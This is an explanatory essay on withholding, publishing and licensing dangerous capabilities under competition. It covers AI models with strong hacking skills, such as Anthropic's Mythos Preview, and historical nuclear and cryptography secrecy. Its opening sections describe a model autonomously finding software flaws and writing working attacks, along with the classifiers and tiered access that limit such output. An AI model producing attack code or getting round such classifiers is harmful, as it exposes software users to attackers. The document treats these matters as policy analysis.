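# Withholding, publishing and licensing dangerous AI capabilities when developers compete

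## What can be withheld, and who has decided it

Developers of artificial intelligence sometimes find that a model they have trained can do something dangerous, such as break into computers or help a user design a pathogen. They can publish the model, sell access to it, give it only to selected users, or keep it inside the company. Competition makes this choice harder, because another company may build and release the same thing weeks or months later. Physicists, cryptographers, security researchers and biologists faced versions of this problem before AI developers did, and they developed most of the methods now in use. Discussions of the subject usually focus on a capability, meaning something a model can do, rather than on the model itself. The models involved are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

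A decision by the American company Anthropic in early 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty of withholding a dangerous capability. On 24 February the company gave its own staff access to an early version of a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that, in testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the new model did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the model for this; the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which other developers were also pursuing. Anthropic nevertheless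 estimated that it would be six to 18 months before another company released a model with similar powers, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and declined to put it on general sale.

### Six things a developer can hold back

"Withholding the model" covers several decisions. One is whether to disclose that the capability exists, which Anthropic tried to keep secret for six weeks. On 26 March Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Using a secret capability can also reveal it. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, credits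 an outside observer with working out on 2 April, from public evidence, that Anthropic had an undisclosed system searching open-source software for flaws.

Developers can withhold the findings made with a capability as well as the capability itself. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 per cent of the software flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues left out the details. Instead, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the documents describing the flaws. Nobody can work out a flaw from its hash, but once the document is published, anyone can confirm that the company already had it when the hash was published.

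A developer can also withhold its training methods. Anthropic's own index of model performance began rising faster with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed to advances by its human researchers. It withheld the details as "research-sensitive" but gave more of them to outside reviewers. That label is consistent with a commercial motive as well as a safety one, and withholding a method slows rivals just as much under either motive.

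Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and alter the model without its developer. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, and withheld its weights from the public for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

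A developer that keeps the weights can still offer hosted access, letting others use the model through the developer's own servers, where it can monitor, limit or end that use. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited their use of the model to security work.

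The narrowest option is to withhold one function and sell the rest. Anthropic attaches classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests, to its models. For later general releases, it planned to always block tasks such as writing computer worms, and to block writing attack code in many or most cases. Defenders also write attack code to test their own systems, so in October 2026 Anthropic offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with less blocking. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has a parallel programme, Daybreak, built around a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

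These options differ in whether the developer can reverse them. It can switch hosted access or a blocked function on and off from one day to the next, but it cannot recall published weights, a described method, a disclosed flaw or the news that something is possible. From that news alone, every competitor learns that the effort will be worthwhile.

### Four inherited ways of deciding

Anthropic made the April decision by itself. According to a footnote in its system card, the company's safety policy did not require the decision. Older fields had established customs or laws for such cases, and four of them recur throughout the AI debate.

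The oldest arrangement is the norm of open science. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, first printed under another title, Merton (1942) described the rules that he thought scientists held each other to. One was "communism" (his quotation marks), which meant that discoveries come out of collaboration and so belong to everyone. They "are assigned to the community", as quoted in *Normative Structure of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021). The discoverer gets credit but does not own the discovery. Each scientist decides when to publish, and no court punishes one who doesn't, but credit goes to whoever publishes first. Competition therefore discourages secrecy, because a scientist who withholds a dangerous result has to expect a less worried colleague to publish it and get the credit.

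Coordinated disclosure developed in software security. The finder of a flaw first tells those who can repair it, then publishes after a fix or a set period. *CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the roles: a finder, who is often also the reporter; a vendor, who makes the software; and sometimes a neutral coordinator and the organisations that run the software. The reporter holds most of the power. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises giving the vendor a chance to act, but lists publishing without the vendor as an option when the vendor has a record of retaliation or threatened lawsuits. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor that ignores a report risks having the flaw published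 while its customers are still exposed. These arrangements do not bind anyone else who finds the same flaw independently.

Under export control, the government decides what must be withheld. An exporter needs a licence before sending listed items or technical knowledge to certain foreign countries or persons. American law extends this requirement to "deemed exports", the sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The scientific norm and the disclosure customs carry no such penalties, but export controls may not bind a developer in another country who works from its own research. States can also act on a model directly. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* notes that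 a US directive forced Anthropic to disable another of its models, Fable 5, worldwide in 2026.

An inventor can get a patent by publishing a description of the invention full enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A patent office decides whether to grant the patent, which gives the holder exclusive rights, normally for 20 years from filing. The holder then decides who may use the invention and on what conditions. A field-of-use licence, for instance, permits use only for stated purposes. An applicant who hides how the invention works can lose the patent, and anyone who uses the invention without permission faces damages and a court order to stop.

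A patent generally binds even someone who made the same invention independently, whereas an ordinary trade secret gives no protection against independent rediscovery, where someone else finds the same result or builds the same capability without access to the first. In principle, this makes the patent the only one of the four private arrangements that a competing developer cannot escape by quickly building the capability itself. But a patent also makes the method permanently public, and a criminal or a hostile state would not seek a licence before using it.

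### The arithmetic of delay

Where no patent or law binds the rival, withholding works only for a while. Lead time is how long a developer holds a capability before a rival has or releases an equivalent. To a first approximation:

net benefit of withholding = (harm avoided per month × lead time in months) − benefits that users forgo

An example with invented numbers shows where this rough formula holds and where it needs correcting. Suppose a publicly released model causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders have repaired their systems, and none afterwards. Repairs take three months from the day defenders first get the model. Ordinary users lose 2 units for every month they wait for access. If the developer releases the model to everyone on the first day, attackers do 30 units of harm during the three months of repairs. The table compares other policies with that baseline, and treats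 three weeks as 0.7 of a month.

| Lead time | Policy | Harm avoided | Benefits forgone | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Defenders get the model at once; public release after 3 months | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 months | Defenders get the model at once; public release after 4 months | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 weeks | Defenders get the model at once; public release when the rival releases | 7 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
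| 3 weeks | Defenders get the model at once; public release after 3 months regardless | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 months | Nobody outside gets the model until the rival releases | 0 | 8 | −8 |

With a four-month lead, defenders finish with a month to spare. The rough formula would credit that fourth month with another 10 units, but nothing is left to protect by then, so lead time beyond the repair time is worth nothing. With a three-week lead, the rival's release reaches attackers when defenders are less than a quarter of the way through. Withholding is still worth something, though not much, and holding on after the rival has released only adds to the cost. (Some users will move to the rival's model at that point, in which case the developer bears more of the loss than they do.)

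In the bottom row, defenders get nothing during the delay, so repair has not begun when the rival releases, and the same 30 units of harm arrive four months late. A delay prevents harm only if repairs are made during it. This is the reasoning behind restricted release, in which only users chosen by the developer or a government get the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose of the April release as giving defenders "a window of time".

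The example assumes that harm continues at full strength until the last repair, which understates the benefit of a short lead. If harm falls steadily as repairs proceed, a three-week lead avoids about 41 per cent of the total harm instead of 23 per cent. Defenders who fix the worst flaws first would avoid even more.

Developers can't easily know their lead over competitors when deciding whether to withhold a model. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and no earlier model had completed it. Those 23 days are far short of six to 18 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around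 seven months ahead of trend, but that estimate doesn't measure its lead over a competitor that is also ahead of trend.

OpenAI, however, kept strict limits on its public versions, so by the end of April a rival had the capability but had not fully released it. The first near-equivalent that anyone could run unsupervised may have been GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had scheduled for release at the end of August, between four and five months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic later judged that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing attack code (Constantin 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). The months until release matter more for estimating the risk from attackers than the weeks until a rival catches up in private.

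Repairs seem to take longer than the hypothetical three months. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of them, about 12 per cent, had been repaired. Many of the reports were recent, so this figure does not measure how long a repair takes, but it suggests that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Users also remain unprotected until they install the repaired version.

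The formula also leaves out the developer's own losses. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but made them generally available only in June, with stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the post that Constantin reports. Everyone who uses software benefits from the harm avoided, while the company that waited loses the sales. A competitor that releases immediately avoids this loss, and formal models of AI races are meant to capture that tension. When several developers have the same capability, the least cautious one determines when it becomes available.

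## State secrecy over nuclear physics and cryptography, 1934 to 2000

In early 1939 physicists in New York and Paris were doing the same experiment, whose result would help show whether an atomic bomb was possible. A few of them tried to keep the result secret by private agreement and failed. A year later a committee of scientists succeeded, and after the war Congress wrote atomic secrecy into law. The American government started with a near monopoly on cryptography and spent the last quarter of the century trying to slow the loss of it.

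### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, released two, those could strike two more atoms and release four, and so on. In a heavy element such as uranium, about 80 doublings would use up roughly a kilogram. Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934. He did not know which element would sustain such a reaction, and parts of the application relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist, but he warned the government that bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones might follow.

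He wanted the patent as a means of control, but publishing it would have spread the idea, so he offered it to the government to keep it secret. The War Office refused in October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the Admiralty accepted the following February. The Patent Office did not publish the patent until 1949.

A secret patent could not stop other physicists from making and announcing the same discovery, so in 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from his patents and found secrecy alien to science.

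In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, a process soon called fission. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

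On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that a bomb might be possible and that he might later cable a proposal to stop publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. The French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

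The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi still thought publication a duty, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another atom. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission, so the number released largely determined whether a chain reaction was practical.

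Szilard also argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results while Joliot published, Columbia would know both groups' results and Joliot only his own, so Joliot would have to agree to withhold too. This might have worked over several rounds, but Columbia would have kept losing credit in the meantime.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a scheme meant to protect physicists' credit for their discoveries. They would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the scheme. Niels Bohr, who doubted that a bomb would work or that secrecy would hold, agreed to go along with it. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical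 Review*. The main group that had not agreed was the French.

Joliot's group turned the scheme down in early April. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were promoting. If somebody else published first, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money for developing nuclear power. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly claimed the Washington group had already announced their result. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives the simpler explanation that the *Physical Review* had published one letter, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

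Given those beliefs, publishing looked better to the French whatever the others did. It would win them the credit if the others kept quiet and protect their share of it if the others published. But they overestimated the competition. According to Weart, only Columbia was then running a similar experiment, and Columbia had been willing to wait.

On 7 April 1939 Joliot's group in France sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal printed it on 22 April. Columbia gave up on secrecy and released its own papers. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, says that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. That may overstate its effect, because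 Hahn and Strassmann had already published the discovery of fission and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. Silence that April would probably have delayed the programmes by months rather than years, though even a short delay would have mattered a good deal in 1939.

### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American physicists continued to. Szilard withheld a paper he finished in February 1940, in which he calculated that a reactor could probably work. In April he raised secrecy with the government's uranium committee, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had also written that a physicist without a reputation gives up more by not publishing and should be compensated, perhaps with extra salary.

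That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but complied after George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the group, made the same request. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI is more reserved, because the German programme also fell far behind for other reasons.

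Leaving the decision to authors could fail even when they meant well, because they might not recognize that their work was sensitive. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay it. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had carried out the first step of the process Turner described. They had broken no promise and had not seen how their work related to fission. Szilard could hardly warn every physicist in the country without spreading the secret himself.

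Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got around this by approaching the journals. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to a subcommittee he chaired at the National Research Council. Its members reviewed the papers by post, and Breit told the editors whether to print them. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The arrangement had no legal force, although the subcommittee included the director of the government's Bureau of Standards.

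The editors kept their side of the agreement. In March 1946 John Tate of the *Physical Review* forwarded a group of withheld papers for publication and warned that printing matters "once regarded as classified" might draw criticism, according to APS News (2024).

By June 1940, with German troops overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley accepted Breit's procedure for withholding papers, which he said he would have opposed six months earlier. Breit also needed only the journal editors to agree, because laboratories that wanted credit had to publish through them. Most of the foreign groups that might have published first had stopped publishing for their own reasons, so Breit never faced a rival who insisted on publishing, as Joliot had.

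### What the missing papers revealed

Outsiders could see the censorship. TIME reported that it was voluntary and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Flerov had a personal reason to look, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium also splits spontaneously, and no American had responded. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, later said that this lack of response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

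Flerov's inference was sound, but it is unclear how much it mattered. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A 1941 British report, which concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb, had already reached Moscow that October through a spy in London. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway gives an example of what publication could reveal. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, wondered whether to publish his method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, but did so. British physicists used it in the work that led to Britain's decision on the bomb, and two Soviet physicists used it for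 their own calculation.

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed far more than any absence of papers from journals. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the bombing, and his physicists now knew that a bomb would work. They also had the Smyth Report, which the American government had published in August 1945, and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. They tested their first bomb in 1949.

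### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic energy secret by default, whereas under ordinary American classification an official decides that particular government information is secret. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, chose to release. The maximum penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States was death. The government has read the definition as covering even what a private citizen works out alone from public sources, which critics call "born secret" information.

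The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb. They reconstructed the information they lacked and tested their own bomb in October 1952.

In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations. Companies could now get permits to see some restricted data, and could own patents on civil nuclear inventions. Congress kept the ban on patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Anyone who made an invention in the field and did not apply for a patent had to report it to the Atomic Energy Commission.

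The new patent rules also allowed compulsory licensing. A few companies had gained their expertise as wartime contractors, and Congress feared that they would patent the industry's essential methods and shut out everyone else. If the Commission found, after a hearing, that a patent was of primary importance to nuclear energy and that licensing it would serve the purposes of the Act, it could require the owner to license it to other qualified firms for a reasonable royalty. Congress limited the power to patents whose applications dated from the first five years, then extended it repeatedly until 1979. The Commission appears never to have imposed such a licence. The power may still have made owners more willing to negotiate, though this would be hard to detect from the record.

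Compulsory licensing spread nuclear technology among approved domestic firms, while restricted data rules kept it from everyone else. The state could do both because it controlled the uranium, licensed every reactor and was often the only customer, so a company could gain little by defying it.

### How a secrecy order works

Patent applications in other fields can contain military secrets too. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a system Congress had used in both world wars. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency judges that publication would do so, the head of the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret, and may not grant the patent while the order lasts. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it annually without limit. During a war or declared national emergency,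 an order stays in force without annual renewal.

An applicant who discloses the invention anyway can lose the application and faces up to two years in prison. The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for losses, but must prove them, which is hard for an invention that has never been on sale. A related rule requires a licence to file abroad within six months of an American application. Around 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures that the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, obtained from the Patent Office. Most covered government-sponsored work.

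The Act gives officials little power over people outside the United States. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password, which Adi Shamir and two colleagues had developed at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had already presented the method at conferences in several countries. The order required them to warn everyone who knew of it that disclosure was a crime. The government withdrew the order within days.

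### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to enforce the born-secret doctrine against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the general design of a hydrogen bomb from encyclopaedias, government publications, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article as an argument against nuclear secrecy. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, asked a federal court to block publication.

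American courts almost never allow prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The government argued that this case was exceptional because the article could help a country without a hydrogen bomb build one sooner. It held that a new combination of public facts could itself be restricted data, so it did not have to claim that Morland had stolen anything. The magazine answered that anyone could repeat his research, and that building a bomb takes far more than a design sketch. In March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, but that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

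The injunction encouraged others to try to work out the weapon design. One researcher found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected material on nuclear weapons, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

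The case collapsed before a higher court could rule on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. The government had some reason for concern, since its experts thought Morland had put together ideas that had taken weapons scientists years to develop. But by suing, it told every reader that the article was substantially right. An injunction against one publisher also did not stop others from working from the same public sources.

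### Secrecy orders and voluntary review in cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American codes and breaks foreign ones, had little outside competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key and only the holder of the matching private key can read it. British government cryptographers had found equivalents of both between 1970 and 1974, but their agency kept this secret until 1997. They lost the credit as a result, and the secrecy delayed the rest of the world by only a few years.

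On 7 July 1977 an engineer named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new cryptography papers and was about to hold a conference on the subject. He warned that circulating such papers abroad without a licence might violate the arms export regulations. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, and the agency said he had written on his own initiative. The IEEE told its authors that compliance was their responsibility. Stanford's lawyers were prepared to defend Hellman but worried about his students, so he presented their papers himself. MIT, which had received thousands of requests for the RSA paper, delayed mailing it for several months.

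In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two privately made inventions. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other covered an inexpensive voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had hoped to sell it to users of citizens' band radio. Davida's university protested and Nicolai went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed the Davida order on a bureaucratic error but defended the attempt to stop the scrambler.

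Inman then became the first head of the NSA to argue his case in public. He said that a published method could help foreign governments protect messages the agency was reading, and that a published attack could expose weaknesses in American systems. Outside researchers could not know which results would do this, and the agency could not tell them without revealing what it could read. Inman suggested that the government might need a power over cryptography like its power over atomic energy. His argument was serious. In the Second World War the Allies had read German and Japanese messages for years because their enemies trusted flawed ciphers, and an academic paper revealing the flaws could have ended that.

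The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group with NSA and academic members to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended voluntary review before publication. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, the agency would ask for changes where it saw a danger, and an advisory committee would consider disputes. Authors could ignore these requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown that any published paper had done harm.

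The arrangement resembled Breit's, but there was no war and no control over the journals. Many researchers sent in their papers, and the agency objected to few. In 1989 it objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, on fast encryption in software, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet, where thousands could read it within a day. Neither Merkle nor Xerox had broken the agreement, but a single reader with a copy could now distribute a paper widely, which had required a journal in 1939.

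### The fundamental-research exemption

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration suspected that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American science. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 papers pulled from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it began. A few weeks later, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported its findings in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel, whose members had seen classified evidence, accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but found that very little of it came from universities and open research. Most had come through espionage, legal and illegal purchases, and third countries.

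The Corson panel recommended leaving most research open and classifying the small part that needed it. In between it saw a narrow grey area, where limited restrictions might make sense if four conditions held together:

- the technology is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves techniques of production;
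- transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other friendly countries that have it protect it equally well.

The last condition deals with rivals. If an adversary without comparable controls already has the knowledge, restrictions hold back American researchers and do little to hinder the adversary.

In September 1985 President Reagan turned much of this into official policy with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the government is to leave the products of "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible. The term covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control, officials should use classification, and they should consider whether it is needed before awarding a grant or contract.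 Agencies may not place other restrictions on unclassified, government-funded research unless a statute allows them.

The exemption does not cover proprietary research, industrial development or product design, so a firm that keeps its results secret for commercial reasons cannot rely on it. A presidential directive cannot override a statute, and the export laws remained in force. Officials wrote a version of the exemption into the export regulations but interpreted it narrowly for encryption software.

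### Encryption as a munition

Encryption products were on the United States Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA, to sell them abroad. Approval depended largely on key length. A cipher with an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible keys, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to allow easy export of certain products with 40-bit keys, while DES, the government's own standard cipher for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys.

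In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second. The table applies that speed to several key lengths, ignoring differences between ciphers.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
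| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

A search finds the key halfway through on average, and the machine broke its first DES message in 56 hours. In 1995, a French researcher had broken a 40-bit message from Netscape's export browser without special equipment, in eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The 40-bit limit therefore left foreign customers open to competent criminals as well as to the NSA. Lotus, an American software company, tried to satisfy both sides in 1996. It used 64-bit keys in the export version of its Notes program but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, leaving the agency only 40 to search.

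The controls worked much better on companies that sold products than on individuals who gave software away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for email. Friends put it on networks inside the United States, and within days people abroad had it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years and dropped the case without charges in January 1996. By then PGP had spread around the world, helped by publicity from the investigation.

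Printed books were exempt from the export controls. In 1994 the State Department ruled that an engineer, Philip Karn, could export a textbook containing the source code (the form in which people write and read programs) of several ciphers. It then refused to let him export a disk with the same code. The government reasoned that a disk is ready to use, whereas someone has to type in the code from a book. PGP's supporters tested that distinction in 1997 by printing the program as a set of books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages.

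### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. The government restricted the export of ciphers but not of hash functions, so Snuffle showed that an unrestricted program could be made into a restricted one. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him that he would need an arms dealer's licence, and at first the requirement appeared to cover his explanatory paper too.

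Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That December she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a deadline or court review. The government maintained that it was regulating what the code did when it ran, regardless of the ideas it expressed. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one, but the majority limited its ruling to source code, excluding finished products. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rules changed before the rehearing. In April 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

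The Clinton administration relaxed export controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, which gave more weight to trade in its licensing. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products of any key length to almost any customer outside a few embargoed countries, after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after notifying the government.

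### Why the controls gave way

The simplest explanation is that foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Many were in the same class as American products the government barred from export. American firms also began developing encryption abroad. RSA Data Security, which sold the MIT system, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 staffed by programmers who had written a widely used free encryption library there. Washington had tried to hold its allies to a common limit, but France relaxed its own strict controls in January 1999 and Germany came out in favour of strong encryption that June.

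But foreign availability alone does not explain the timing. Strong ciphers had been available outside the United States since at least the early 1990s, and Clinton had stated in his 1996 order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. By 1999, the cost to American companies had grown. The National Research Council had estimated in 1996 that the controls cost them at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales, and internet commerce was growing fast. A bill to abolish most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, while the bill was awaiting a vote.

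The free-speech rulings, which concerned individuals publishing source code, explain a narrower part of the change. The January 2000 rules treated source code more generously than anything else, apparently in response to Bernstein and Junger. A company selling a finished product could not have relied on either case. Commercial pressure, which foreign competition had made hard to resist, seems to explain the retail rules better.

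The controls may still have been useful. The NSA wanted most of the world's ordinary traffic to stay readable for longer, which depended on the encryption that Microsoft, Netscape and Lotus built into their products by default. The controls could help with this even though capable foreign governments could write their own strong ciphers. The National Research Council's panel, most of whose members had security clearances, accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and recommended loosening them gradually rather than ending them. The intelligence gained in those years remains classified, so outsiders cannot properly weigh it against the lost sales.

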